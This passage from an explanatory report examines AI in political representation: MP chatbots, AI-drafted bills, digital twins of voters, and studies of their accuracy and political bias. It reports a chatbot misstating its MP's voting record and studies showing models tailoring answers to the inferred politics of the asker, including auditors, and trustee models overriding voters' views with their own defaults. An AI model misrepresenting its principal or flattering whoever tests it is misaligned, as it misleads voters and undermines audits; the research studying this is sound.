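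Rymon expects constant measurement of public opinion to reduce representatives' freedom too. A member who can see every morning that 70% of constituents oppose a bill will have to justify voting for it, which pushes trustees towards acting as delegates. But the figure depends on the design of the measurement. During the Yellow Vest protests in France in 2019, the government and the protesters ran rival consultations on the same company's software. The government's version covered four themes, gave people no way to debate, and did not show which proposals were popular. The protesters' version covered eight themes and let people debate, vote and see the rankings.

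Revel and Pénigaud don't think a collective will exists apart from the procedure for finding it, so an AI summary of what a group wants can be reasonable or unreasonable but never simply correct. They would treat any such summary as a compass that helps people choose a direction, and would have it inform representatives without binding them. Lechterman reaches a similar conclusion in Interaksyon, where he favours tools that improve human political judgement over replacing politicians.

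### Chatbots that speak for politicians

Mark Sewards, the Labour MP for Leeds South West and Morley, launched a chatbot of himself, AI Mark, in August 2025. Neural Voice, the company behind AI Steve, made it for free from his contributions in Parliament, his social media profiles and his correspondence with constituents, according to West Leeds Dispatch's *MP Mark Sewards launches AI version of himself*. His register of interests, on TheyWorkForYou's *Mark Sewards* page, lists £3,000 of support from the company.

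AI Mark was supposed to answer questions about casework and policy while the office was closed. Sewards writes in *What ‘AI Mark’ taught me about the realities of the new technology* that with loose restrictions, the chatbot could hold a useful conversation but was also more likely to write dating profiles for strangers who asked. After thousands of conversations, he tightened the restrictions so far that it responded only to key phrases. It did answer some constituents' questions about potholes, streetlights and housing.

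The chatbot saved Sewards no time, because he read every transcript to make sure he hadn't missed a constituent's question. Keeping a human responsible requires roughly this much checking. If he had stopped reading, he would have saved time but would not have known what the chatbot was telling people in his voice. Raconteur reports that when a journalist asked about cuts to Universal Credit, a welfare benefit, the chatbot claimed Sewards had opposed a cut he had voted for. A constituent could check that claim against the voting record, but presumably only someone who already doubted the answer would bother.

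Victoria Honeyman, who lectures on British politics at the University of Leeds, pointed out that people often bring an MP their most distressing problems. A wrong answer to someone facing eviction could lead to them losing their home. Sewards at least controlled the chatbot version of himself. In January 2024 a political action committee released Dean.Bot, a short-lived chatbot version of the American presidential candidate Dean Phillips (GZERO Media, 2024), so a group of supporters was speaking for the candidate.

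By the 2026 US midterm elections, campaigns were using similar chatbots on a much larger scale. Companies loaded a model with campaign material and had it text voters, usually after a human had sent the first message. Vector Political told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations (*Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, 2026). Between 5% and 10% of people replied, and 10% to 20% of those exchanged ten or more texts.

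Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, said he was "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots to text voters anyway, so that they would feel heard. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) explains that the bots record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. These jobs conflict because a bot that has just changed a voter's mind will record the new opinion as hers. The candidate also hears nothing from the 90% or more of voters who never reply.

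North Dakota and California require campaigns to tell voters in the first message that they are talking to a machine. Josh Justice, who runs a person-to-person texting company, told NPR that a disclaimer helps a lot but "defeats the purpose" of the exchange, which was contact between a campaign and a voter. His business competes with the bots, but his objection is reasonable, because a volunteer who hears the same complaint at forty doors may argue with the candidate about it.

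Voters are also automating their side. *The Slop Gap* (Davey, 2026) describes a surge of mail to the British Parliament now that AI has made letters so easy to write. People still expect a personal reply, and MPs such as Mike Reader have drawn criticism for using AI to help answer constituents. If a constituent's agent writes the letter and the MP's model answers it, neither person has read the correspondence they both approved.

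### Models that help to write laws

The UK Parliament uses AI cautiously in at least one office. According to UK Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026), a tool in the House of Commons lists earlier questions to ministers that are at least 80% similar to a new one, and staff decide whether the new question breaks the rule against repetition. The tool's task is narrow, and a clerk can check a match by reading the two questions side by side.

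The US Congress has gone much further. In summer 2026 the office of Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican representative from Florida, filed an amendment to the annual defence bill. The first line of the amendment's summary contained a time stamp and the words "Claude responded". Luna was not embarrassed and said most staff use such tools. The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) reports that members and staff also use chatbots to sort constituents' mail, suggest witnesses and write questions for hearings.

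House guidance lets staff use a model to help draft a bill, but forbids them to finalise legislation with it or give it constituents' personal information. Most staff the Post interviewed didn't know the rules, and nobody it asked knew of anyone being formally disciplined for breaking them. Some offices set their own rules. Senator Elissa Slotkin lets her staff use AI to speed up their work but not to produce final versions of speeches, and she holds unannounced inspections.

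Chatbots can also make a legislator more independent. Amber Hulse, a state senator in South Dakota, uses AI for policy research, speeches and writing legislation. Legislators there have no full-time staff, so without AI, someone in her position might turn to a lobbyist's draft, which would be much more clearly written to serve a particular interest than a draft from a general-purpose model.

In December 2026 Maggy Krell, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, planned to propose an amendment to the state constitution that would stop AI from replacing human decisions in lawmaking. "AI is not the 4th branch of government," she told NPR (*A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write*, 2026). The amendment would not completely ban AI from drafting laws, and legislators could still use models to research, compare and summarise them. But a law would be invalid if AI had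 replaced human judgement in making it. The amendment would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber and then voters' approval.

Krell didn't explain how anyone would show that AI had replaced human judgement. Suppose a member asks a model for a bill to limit rent increases, receives twelve clauses, changes two words and introduces the bill. She chose the aim, but the exemptions, penalties and start date came from the model. A log of the conversation would show who wrote each clause, but not whether she had thought about them. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told NPR that legislation of this kind has to be precise about what it forbids and to whom. A vague test could also give opponents of any law a new way to attack it in court.

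The legal scholar Cary Coglianese told NPR that AI could reduce mistakes and human prejudice in lawmaking, but he worried that legislators who relied on it too much would stop thinking problems through. Calo worried that new members might never learn to write laws at all. Both dangers exist even if members keep the final say, because members who can't write laws will struggle to notice what is wrong with a draft.

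### If the member always agrees with the model

The same problem is clearest with a human proxy, which Miller offered to be, as by some accounts did the two people who stood for Gaitana. The proxy is legally the representative, whom voters elected and can remove. But if Cheyenne had elected Miller and then replaced him with his neighbour on the same terms, the decisions would have stayed the same, while rewriting VIC's instructions would have changed them. The human in the seat makes no difference to the decisions, so it is hard to see how he could be the one representing anybody.

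Miller at least announced his plan to let a model decide. A member who announced no such plan can gradually start doing the same without her voters knowing. Keeping a human responsible then gives voters someone to blame, even though that person isn't making the decisions.

Defenders of AI assistance reply that legislators have never worked alone. Party whips tell members how to vote, and most members usually comply. Staff write their speeches. Interest groups often draft bills that members introduce with few changes. Defenders argue that if a backbencher who follows the whip 99 times out of 100 represents her constituents, so does one who follows a model.

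This reply is partly right. A member in a safe seat who never reads a bill and always votes with the party is already close to a human proxy. But voters saw the party's name on the ballot and had some idea what it stood for. An operator could similarly inform voters by publishing a model's instructions, though voters would learn less from them than from a party's thirty-year record.

The more important difference is that whips depend on the members they instruct. If forty backbenchers threaten to rebel over a benefit cut, the leadership has to bargain with them, and sometimes it changes the bill. A member has no such leverage over an AI company. As the Post notes, a speechwriter can be summoned or fired, while chatbots belong to companies that the same lawmakers are supposed to regulate. Rival whips also give opposing instructions, whereas members of every party may consult the same model,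 and they are much less likely to catch an error they all share.

So a member who uses a model has to be able to refuse its advice when she has good reason to. To keep that ability, she could write down her own view before seeing the model's, and publish the cases where the two differed. Enríquez and colleagues suggest that AI tools should offer several options instead of one recommendation, and that designers should add some friction so that people have to think. All of this takes time, which members hope to save by using a model.

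A member's independence from the model also gets harder to defend as models improve. If a model's forecasts of a policy's effects are right nine times out of ten, and a member overrules ten of them and is right about two, her independence has made her decisions worse. A conscientious member would start to defer, and on forecasts she probably should, but policy decisions can involve more than forecasts. In October 2026 South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, drew criticism for citing Google's Gemini in support of letting the heads of investigative agencies attend cabinet meetings. A more accurate model could better predict what would happen if they attended, but that wouldn't settle how close investigators should be to a government they may have to investigate.

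A member could accept the model's estimates of how many homes a flood wall would protect and how many minutes a bus line would save, then choose between the two projects herself. This is probably the best way to divide the work. But she may vote differently if her briefing opens with forty flooded families than if it opens with 5,000 late commuters, and she will usually see only one version.

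## How accurately models reproduce what voters want

A model that advises a councillor or votes in a citizen's place has to get people's views right. It may need to predict how one particular person would choose, or how many people in a town would choose each option. Totals are easier to predict because mistakes can cancel out. If a model counts 500 supporters of a bus line as opponents and 500 opponents as supporters, its total is correct even though it has misjudged 1,000 people. That is accurate enough for a mayor who only wants to know which side is larger, but it is much worse if each of those people has a digital twin that votes, because 1,000 votes would go against the views of the people they represent.

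Early tests measured how well models reproduced the answers of groups. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* summarises two from 2023. Argyle and colleagues found that GPT-3, given personal backstories, reproduced the spread of answers in many kinds of people. Santurkar and colleagues found that models matched some groups better than others, and best matched young, low-income moderates who had not finished high school. Those models are long out of date, and in later tests the best-matched groups were different, but models have usually matched some group less well than the rest.

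### The Brazilian experiment

During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, a website called Brazucracia showed volunteers two policy proposals at a time and asked which they preferred. The 67 proposals came from the programmes of the left-wing Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and the right-wing Jair Bolsonaro. One pair, for example, was fighting tax evasion and privatising more state companies. Gudiño and colleagues used the resulting 8,719 choices by 267 people to test whether language models could predict such preferences.

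Gudiño and colleagues randomly assigned half of the participants to a training group and turned each of its choices into a short text. One might describe a 26-year-old liberal man with a master's degree, living in Rio de Janeiro, who chose the proposal on tax evasion. Each pair of proposals appeared in both orders, because models can favour whichever option comes first. They then fine-tuned six models on these texts and had each model predict the other half's choices.

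Guessing would be right half the time. Llama 2 was right 76.7% of the time, GPT-3.5 Turbo 70.4%, and Mistral and Falcon a little over 69%. BERT, an older and much smaller model used for comparison, scored 50.8%.

Gudiño and colleagues also compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes, much as an election does, that people back everything in their own side's programme. Under this rule, a left-wing participant always prefers Lula's proposals to those from outside his programme, and a conservative always prefers Bolsonaro's. The rule was 71% accurate on left-wing participants' choices of Lula's proposals. All six models were at least 80% accurate, and Llama 2 beat the rule by 15 points. The models beat the rule in 21 of 24 comparisons across both sides and both programmes. They were also right 65% to 77% of the time when both proposals came from the same programme, where the rule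 makes no prediction.

The bundle rule is a fairly easy benchmark to beat, because a model could do so just by learning which proposals are popular with almost everybody, without knowing anything about individuals. A stricter benchmark would always pick whichever proposal the training group liked better. The models were tested on new people but on the same 67 proposals they had seen in training, whereas a twin in a legislature would also face bills that nobody in its training data had considered.

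The models received only demographic facts, such as age, sex, education and location, and each person's self-declared political leaning, but nothing the person had said about any policy. They would have made identical predictions on every pair for two liberal women of the same age and education in the same city. So the 76.7% measures how well a model can guess a person's preferences from these general traits, which is much less than Hidalgo wants from a twin. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and far more capable ones have replaced them.

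For each proposal, Gudiño and colleagues calculated a win rate, the share of its pairings in which people chose it. They then measured how well the win rates in a small sample matched those among all 267 people, using R squared, which is 100% when the two sets match perfectly. A random 5% of participants gave an R squared of about 30%, which rose to about 75% when the researchers added a model's predictions for a fifth of the remaining people.

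The improvement is large partly because the starting point is so poor. A 5% sample of the 267 participants is only 13 people. They would have made about 430 choices in total, so each proposal would have appeared in only about 13 pairs, and win rates from so few comparisons are mostly noise. With a 25% sample, the models added only about 7 to 10 points. Changing which demographic facts the models received barely changed the match, which fits the suspicion that they had mainly learned which proposals were popular. That is useful for estimating totals, but it does little to represent someone with unusual views. The "whole group" was 267 volunteers on a website, so these results don't measure opinion in Brazil.

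### Adding what people have said

One way to improve accuracy is to give the model each person's own words. In 2024 Park and colleagues built language-model "twins" of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. People's answers can change, so the researchers divided each twin's accuracy by how consistently the person answered the same questions two weeks later. If someone repeats 80% of their answers and the twin matches 68%, the twin scores 0.85. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports scores on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, of 0.83 for twins built from interviews and 0.86 for twins built from interviews and survey answers. Models with only demographic facts scored 0.74. Fulay and colleagues expected interviews to bring a similar gain for their shareholders.

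Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* and got much worse results. They noted that the data from Park's study are not public, so it is hard to know how far the interviews had already covered the test questions. They built each of their own digital twins from one person's answers to more than 500 questions about themselves. The same people then took part in 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to misinformation, and their twins answered the same questions.

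| What the model had about each person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and answers picked at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing, but the model answered | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Those facts and answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy means closeness on the answer scale. A twin that answers 6 when its owner answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833, so even random answers do fairly well. The 500 answers raised accuracy by 0.002 over demographic facts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Correlation measures whether people whose twins give high answers also give high answers themselves. The extra data improved correlation more, but a correlation of 0.197 still accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people.

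Peng and colleagues explain how twins can get better at ranking people without getting closer to their actual answers. Suppose two people with similar backgrounds rate how much they feel they lack control at 2 and 4 out of 7. With demographic facts alone, both twins answer 3. With the full data, they answer 3 and 5. The twins are now in the right order, which is enough for a researcher who only wants to rank people, but each is still one point off. If 5 or more counted as a yes vote, the second twin would now vote yes for someone who would have voted no, whereas the twin given only demographic facts would have voted no.

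Correlations were lower still on political questions. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the best correlation, 0.232, came from the older GPT-4.1 with its randomness set to zero. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a study using personality questionnaires, likewise found that low average error did not prove that a model had captured an individual. Many of the models it tested stayed close to how people in general answer.

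Most of the 500 questions had nothing to do with politics, and someone's view on privatisation probably reveals more about their view on taxes than a personality test does. The Brazilian data offer some support for this. When GPT-3.5 Turbo predicted the rest of a participant's choices between proposals, its predictions improved the match with the whole group more if it had seen some of that participant's own choices than if it had only demographic facts. The negative results therefore count less against an agent that has just interviewed its owner about the subject than against a general-purpose copy of a person, though no interview could cover all the bills a twin would vote on.

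In the budget experiment by Anthis and colleagues, agents interviewed participants just before representing them. Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately and had said nothing they wouldn't have said. Their answers show how accurate the agents seemed to them, but people can recognise themselves even in a fairly generic statement. Better predictions may also do little to close the gap in satisfaction between being represented and speaking for oneself, because how accurately participants thought their agent had represented them explained almost none of it.

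### Voting and arguing in someone's place

A political choice usually involves more than answering one question at a time. In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) had models vote in place of 180 students who had taken part in an experiment on how Zurich should spend 60,000 francs. In the main version, each voter chose five of 24 projects. When GPT-4 Turbo received a survey-based description of each student's district, interests and priorities, its choices matched a little over two of the student's own, on average. Without the descriptions it matched about one and a half, and random picks would have matched about one.

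The descriptions also introduced a new error, as GPT-4 Turbo favoured projects in a student's own district or favourite category more heavily than the students did. Students gave nearly half of their votes to such projects and spread the rest more widely. A student who lives in the north of the city and likes trams may still vote for a playground in the south, perhaps because she thinks families there need it. A model that chooses projects only to match her profile will make her look more selfish than she is.

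The layout of the ballot also affected the models' votes. When Yang and colleagues reversed the list of projects, Llama 2's new collective ranking had a slightly negative correlation with the original. GPT-4 Turbo's ranking changed less when the list was reversed, but reversing the projects' identification numbers moved some of its least popular projects up the ranking. Each agent still gave a convincing explanation for its vote, so a voter who checked her agent's reasons couldn't have told that the numbering had affected the result.

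The consensus experiment in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* came closer to debate. In each group of three to five people, participants wrote their opinions, a model drafted a statement from them, and the model revised the draft after each participant criticised it. The researchers fine-tuned other language models to write only the criticisms, using the participant's opinion and the draft. One participant worried that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people out of the country. The larger fine-tuned model's criticism included the same concern, while the smaller model's only expressed approval of the draft.

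The study sensibly judges a representative by whether the final result is just as good for the person it represents, even if it uses different words. The fine-tuned models did well by this standard, even when they replaced everyone in the group. However, another model estimated how much the participants would have agreed with the result, and nobody asked the participants. On a second measure, it made little difference which model replaced a single person, probably because the drafting model tended to ignore unusual criticisms. A poor representative can pass such a test if the person it replaces already had little influence. The paper proposes using these models to simulate decisions, but does not recommend them as substitutes for accountable people.

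To represent a voter well, a model must also change its position when the voter would. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) gave the same material to people and to models playing those people, then compared how far their opinions moved. All five frontier models failed the test, mostly on subjects tied to people's identities. An agent could therefore start a debate with the voter's opinion and end with one the voter would not have reached.

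A model that knows exactly what a voter wants can still recommend the wrong party if it misjudges the parties' positions. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) gave Google's Gemini the policy preferences and priorities of 6,022 respondents to a German election survey and had it recommend a party to each. For just under 70% of them, Gemini chose the same party as a formula that used experts' ratings of the parties' positions. Some of the disagreement may arise because Gemini places the parties differently from the experts. If Gemini rated the conservative CDU/CSU as more moderate on immigration than the experts did, for example, it would steer some opponents of immigration towards the far-right AfD.

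### Swiss parties rebuilt from their records

Politicians leave a much longer record than most voters, which should make them easier to model. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* built twins of six Swiss parties from the votes and speeches of 138 members of parliament between 2003 and 2023. A model organised each member's record into a network of policies, documents, votes and the people affected. An agent for each member then used this network to state a position on proposals that went to national votes between 2024 and 2026. Each agent received its member's recorded vote, so it had to supply the reasons for the vote but did not have to predict it.

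Another model combined these positions into a short statement for the party and revised it over five rounds of criticism from the agents. The thesis counted a faction of the party as covered if its agents rated the statement at least 3.75 out of 5 on average for representing their views. The generated statement clearly covered more factions than the party's own press release on 9 of 10 proposals for the Centre and 10 of 12 for the Social Democrats, but only 7 of 11 for the right-wing Swiss People's Party.

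Since agents did all the rating, the result depends on whether they judge statements as the real members would. As a check, a model also rated the press releases using what the same members had said in parliament about the proposals. Its ratings had a correlation with the agents' ratings of 0.68 for the Social Democrats, but only 0.25 for the Centre and 0.22 for the People's Party. The Centre's nine successes out of ten are therefore much weaker evidence than they appear.

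The thesis suggests that conservative opinion may be more varied, or that speakers on the right may more often describe a situation than demand a particular action. It doesn't rule out gaps in the models' training data as an explanation. The comparison is also a little unfair to the press releases, because parties write them partly to look united and so have reason to leave out their factions' doubts.

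### Groups that models misjudge

Similarly, all six Brazilian models predicted liberals' choices more accurately than those of conservatives and centrists, and did better for college-educated participants than for others. Gudiño and colleagues retrained the models on equal numbers from the groups they compared, so a shortage of conservatives in the data doesn't explain the lower accuracy for conservatives. Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.

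The clearest evidence on newer models comes from Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Llama model profiles of real American voters, including race, gender, age, education and ideology, and had them predict each person's vote in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. For 2020, both models predicted about 85% of votes correctly. Claude's estimate of the Democratic vote share was off by only 3.1 percentage points, but in a two-party race that means a 6.2-point error in the margin between the candidates.

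Claude's estimates were much less accurate for some groups than for the electorate as a whole. In 2020, it underestimated the Democratic share by 10.6 points among men and by 10.8 points among voters with no more than a high school education. It underestimated the Democratic share in both groups in all three elections. Its estimate for Native American voters was 13.5 points too high, though that figure is based on only 89 people. Claude exaggerated real differences between groups, and its estimate of the gap between men and women was about three times the true size. When profiles included only gender, Claude predicted that every man would vote for one candidate and every woman for the other.

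Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, so taking the majority answer from several runs would correct few of its mistakes. Qi and colleagues also tried telling the model not to under-represent the voter's racial or ethnic community. For 2020, this instruction roughly doubled Claude's worst error for a racial group, from 12.4 to 25.8 points.

Leaving facts out of the profile sometimes reduced Claude's errors for groups of voters. Omitting gender cut its largest error for a gender group by 42%, and omitting education cut its largest error for an education group by 64%. But when race was omitted, its estimate of the Democratic share among Black voters went from nearly correct to 18.5 points too low. Accuracy on individuals barely changed in any of these cases, so a developer who measured only that would have missed these changes.

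Models can also understate disagreement within a group. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared simulated Singaporeans with real survey respondents and found that the simulations kept only about a quarter of the variation in opinion. On eight questions, all the simulated people gave the same answer. The simulations kept much more of the variation in opinions on homosexuality, apparently because the models identified the subject as controversial in Singapore. Simulated voters could therefore be unanimous on a local issue that divides the real voters, because little had been written about the dispute.

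### A town that votes 52 to 48

Suppose 48% of a town's voters favour the left on some decision and 52% favour the right, and each voter has a twin that votes for them. The left's predicted share consists of left-wing voters whose twins get them right, plus right-wing voters whose twins get them wrong:

predicted left share = 0.48 × accuracy for the left + 0.52 × (1 − accuracy for the right)

If accuracy is 77% for both sides, about what the best Brazilian model achieved overall, the left's predicted share is 0.370 + 0.120, or 48.9%. The right still wins, even though nearly a quarter of the twins vote against their owners' wishes. If the twins are instead 80% accurate for the left and 65% accurate for the right, the left's predicted share becomes 0.384 + 0.182, or 56.6%, and the left wins. These two accuracy figures are invented, but accuracy was also higher for the left in the Brazilian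 results.

Average accuracy is also lower in the second case, at 72.2%, but that isn't what changes the winner. Two more invented cases show this.

| Accuracy for the left | Accuracy for the right | Average accuracy | Predicted left share | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 77% | 77% | 48.9% | Right (correct) |
| 80% | 65% | 72.2% | 56.6% | Left (wrong) |
| 72.2% | 72.2% | 72.2% | 49.1% | Right (correct) |
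| 95% | 90% | 92.4% | 50.8% | Left (wrong) |

A set of twins that is correct for 92% of voters can predict the wrong winner, while one that is correct for 72% can predict the right one, because the result also depends on whether the errors favour one side. If the twins are equally accurate for both sides' voters, their errors narrow the winning margin but don't change the winner, as long as the twins are right more than half of the time. Chance can still reverse a close vote in a small place. With 77% accuracy on both sides and independent errors, the wrong side would win such a vote about one time in five among 1,000 voters, but about one time in 200 among 10,000.

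The effect of unequal errors doesn't shrink as the electorate grows. If the twins are 80% accurate for the left, the town's result flips once their accuracy for the right drops below about 77.7%, little more than two points lower. Bigger majorities are safer, but with the invented accuracies of 80% for the left and 65% for the right, even a 70% majority for the right would shrink to 51.5%. Unequal error therefore matters more than average error in deciding who wins, and a developer who publishes only the average leaves out the more important information.

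Officials who knew both accuracies could correct the total. In the 80% and 65% case, 35% of right-wing voters have twins that wrongly vote left. Subtracting 35 percentage points from the predicted 56.6% and dividing the result by 0.45, the difference between 80% and 35%, gives the true 48%. But officials would need to measure the accuracies on the issue at hand, because errors can change from one vote to the next, as Qi and colleagues found for racial groups. That would require an opinion poll of real voters from both sides. The correction would also fix only the total, and 35% of right-wing voters would still have a twin that voted left.

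## Political bias in models and what happens when they must judge

A voter can tell her digital twin what she thinks about taxes, buses and policing, but if the next bill is about licensing dog breeders, the twin has to rely on its defaults. An AI office-holder would face this problem most weeks, because no platform covers everything that comes before a council.

If those defaults lean the same way each time, the errors don't cancel out, however large the electorate. Political bias, a systematic tendency to favour some political views over others, is therefore a bigger problem in a representative than in a chatbot that helps with homework. The more judgement voters leave to the model, the worse the problem gets, so it should be worse in a trustee than in a delegate.

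### The same voters with a delegate and with a trustee

*From Delegates to Trustees* measured how much difference this makes. The researchers had GPT-4o invent 100 American voters, each with a biography giving their job, income, religion and party. Four models then voted on fifteen policies on each voter's behalf. Ten were contested, such as immigration, abortion and the minimum wage. Experts largely agree on the other five, which were vaccination for schoolchildren, genetically modified food, fluoride in water, low tariffs and limits on carbon emissions. Every policy also appeared in a reversed version, which helps to expose a model that tends to say yes regardless of the policy.

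The researchers first asked each model for its own view, without reference to any voter. On the contested policies, these default views were mostly liberal. All four models favoured universal healthcare and more immigration, and opposed stricter regulation of abortion. But the defaults weren't always coherent. Claude Sonnet opposed raising the minimum wage and also opposed keeping it level or lowering it.

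As a delegate, the model predicted how the voter would vote. As a trustee, it made no prediction. It scored from 0 to 100 how well off the voter would be if the policy passed and if it failed, in the short term and in the long term. A formula then combined the scores:

benefit = w × long-term score + (1 − w) × short-term score

Here w is the weight on the long term, and the vote goes to whichever outcome has the higher benefit. (A second version scored six five-year periods and discounted the later ones.)

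One invented voter, Maria, is a Republican manager who looks after her elderly parents. As her delegate, Claude Sonnet voted against universal healthcare. As her trustee, it scored universal healthcare 55 for the short term and 70 for the long term, and the alternative 75 and 50. With equal weights, both average 62.5, so Maria's vote depends on whether the weight w, which she doesn't choose, is above or below one half.

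The table gives the share of votes on contested policies that matched the model's own default view.

| Whose votes | Model as delegate | Model as trustee, long-term interests weighted heavily |
|---|---|---|
| All voters, Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| All voters, Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| All voters, GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| All voters, GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
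| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Voters earning under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Voters earning over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

Averaged over the four models, support for more immigration rose from 59% with delegates to 92% with trustees. Votes cast on behalf of Republicans account for most of the overall shift. If the rates in the table applied to a town of 60 Republicans and 40 Democrats, delegates would cast 48% of votes on a contested policy for the side the model is biased toward, and that side would narrowly lose. With trustees, it would win with 72%.

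On the five policies where experts agree, the trustees also moved closer to the experts' view, as their defenders would hope. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%, and Republicans' agreement with the experts across the five policies rose from 68% to 87%. But the models' default positions on these policies already matched the experts' in almost every case. The same drift towards a model's default may therefore look like good judgment when the default is right and like bias when people disagree about what is right.

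Even if the model had worked out what would benefit people, the contested votes could still be biased, as another invented voter, Margaret, shows. She is a Republican in poor health who supports her daughter and grandchildren. GPT-4o scored a universal pension far above the alternative for her in both the short term (85 to 50) and the long term (90 to 40), so foresight doesn't explain the changed vote. The vote changed because the trustee counted the money she would receive and gave little or no weight to her belief in self-reliance. Plenty of people knowingly vote against their own financial interest. Unlike Burke's trustee, who could claim to weigh the good of the whole nation, this one weighs only what is good for Margaret.

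The experiment's voters are fictional, so nobody could check whether the delegates predicted them correctly or whether the trustees served them well. GPT-4o mini was a poor trustee. It voted to allow genetically modified food for practically everyone, but when the researchers reversed the question, it voted to ban it for 97% of them. Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o moved towards their defaults on most policies under both wordings, so a habit of saying yes can't explain their results. All four models are old, but the larger model from each company showed the wider gap between the two roles on contested policies, which gives little reason to expect better models to close it.

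### Tests of models from 2026

Whether current models would fill the gaps in a liberal direction depends on their defaults, and recent tests of those defaults have produced different results. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) asked several models more than two dozen political questions for The Washington Post and limited each answer to 30 words. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. Google's Gemini gave both sides more than 90% of the time, even on whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. Grok, which Elon Musk promotes as "anti-woke", gave more right-leaning answers than any other model but even more wholly left-leaning ones. Arya, which the right-wing site Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave twelve left-leaning answers for every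 right-leaning one.

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, had six models write speeches, policy briefs, letters and other texts in Swedish about 107 proposals before Sweden's September election. OpenAI's model looked the most neutral. On 77 of the proposals, most of what it wrote was balanced or ambivalent, compared with only nine for Grok.

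The two tests used different languages, questions and possibly versions of the model, but the length of the answers probably matters too. A thirty-word answer leaves little room for the other side, which is partly why Anthropic objected to Schaul's test. OpenAI said it couldn't replicate his findings. Longer answers are certainly a more realistic test of a chatbot, but short ones may be more relevant for a representative, because a vote is a single word.

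Bruinsma and colleagues' results also need careful reading. A prompt they classed as neutral could ask for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which invites support, and no model was mostly against any of the 107 proposals. On average, the five models other than Grok even supported both a third legal gender and the repeal of Sweden's Gender Recognition Act. Comparisons between models are safer, because all six received the same prompts. Grok opposed the third gender. It also strongly supported making health and education staff report undocumented migrants, while the other five were close to neutral, and it favoured banning burqas in public and deporting people for minor offences more than they did.

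The Social Democrats were the nearest party to all six models, but the differences between parties were too small to distinguish from chance. The measure codes each party's position as 1 or 2 points for or against a proposal, never as zero, so a model that scored zero on everything would come out nearest to the party that most often answered "agree" or "disagree" without the word "completely". A cautious model may therefore appear close to a party partly because the party gave milder answers, regardless of which side it took.

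Bias can also take forms that a left–right scale doesn't capture. Researchers at the University of Copenhagen found that popular chatbots placed themselves at or to the left of the centre on Danish candidate tests. They then had chatbots recommend parties to fictitious voters built from real candidates' answers. The chatbots recommended both the left-wing Red–Green Alliance and the right-wing Liberal Alliance too often (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers*, 2026). Some models never gave the Conservatives or Venstre, two long-established parties, as a first choice. A voter whose views fit one of those parties would have had no way of knowing that the chatbot had left it out.

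### Questionnaires and the person asking

The oldest way to measure a model's politics is to give it a questionnaire designed for people, such as the Political Compass, and make it choose from fixed answers. This is easy to do and allows direct comparison with parties and voters. In 2024, Röttger and colleagues showed that the results depended heavily on the wording and framing of the questions. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight smaller models using 300 variations of the Political Compass and 14 languages. Most of the models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the language, the phrasing of the instructions and the format of the answers all significantly affected their scores, so a single score from one version of the test is weak evidence of a model's politics.

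Models' answers depend even more on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested six leading models on 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagree. When the asker gave no introduction, the models were closer to Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. When the asker began with "As a conservative Republican", this fell to 14–43%. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose to 85–93%, a smaller change, though the models also had less room to move in that direction.

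Törnberg and Schimmel also had the models describe who was asking the plain questions. The models nearly always described a researcher, pollster or academic, and 75% of the time they picked the Democratic answer as the one this person wanted to hear. A model's stated expectations may not match what drives its answers. Still, some of the left-wing lean in earlier studies may have come from models adjusting their answers to suit the professors testing them.

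Here a single phrase about the voter's party moved the answers across the whole range of policy. Adjusting to party seems right for a delegate, but a twin that works this way would represent a Republican voter as a standard Republican, even on the subjects where she disagrees with her party. With an AI mayor, an official who wanted a particular decision might get it by mentioning his politics in the covering note.

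The effect seems much weaker in ordinary use. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports preliminary results from 160 Americans who asked ChatGPT election questions from their own accounts just before the midterms. They did so with the chatbot's memory of past conversations switched on and off. Memory moved the answers towards the user's party by about a tenth of a standard deviation, which few users would notice. The chatbot recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

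### Votes on real proposals

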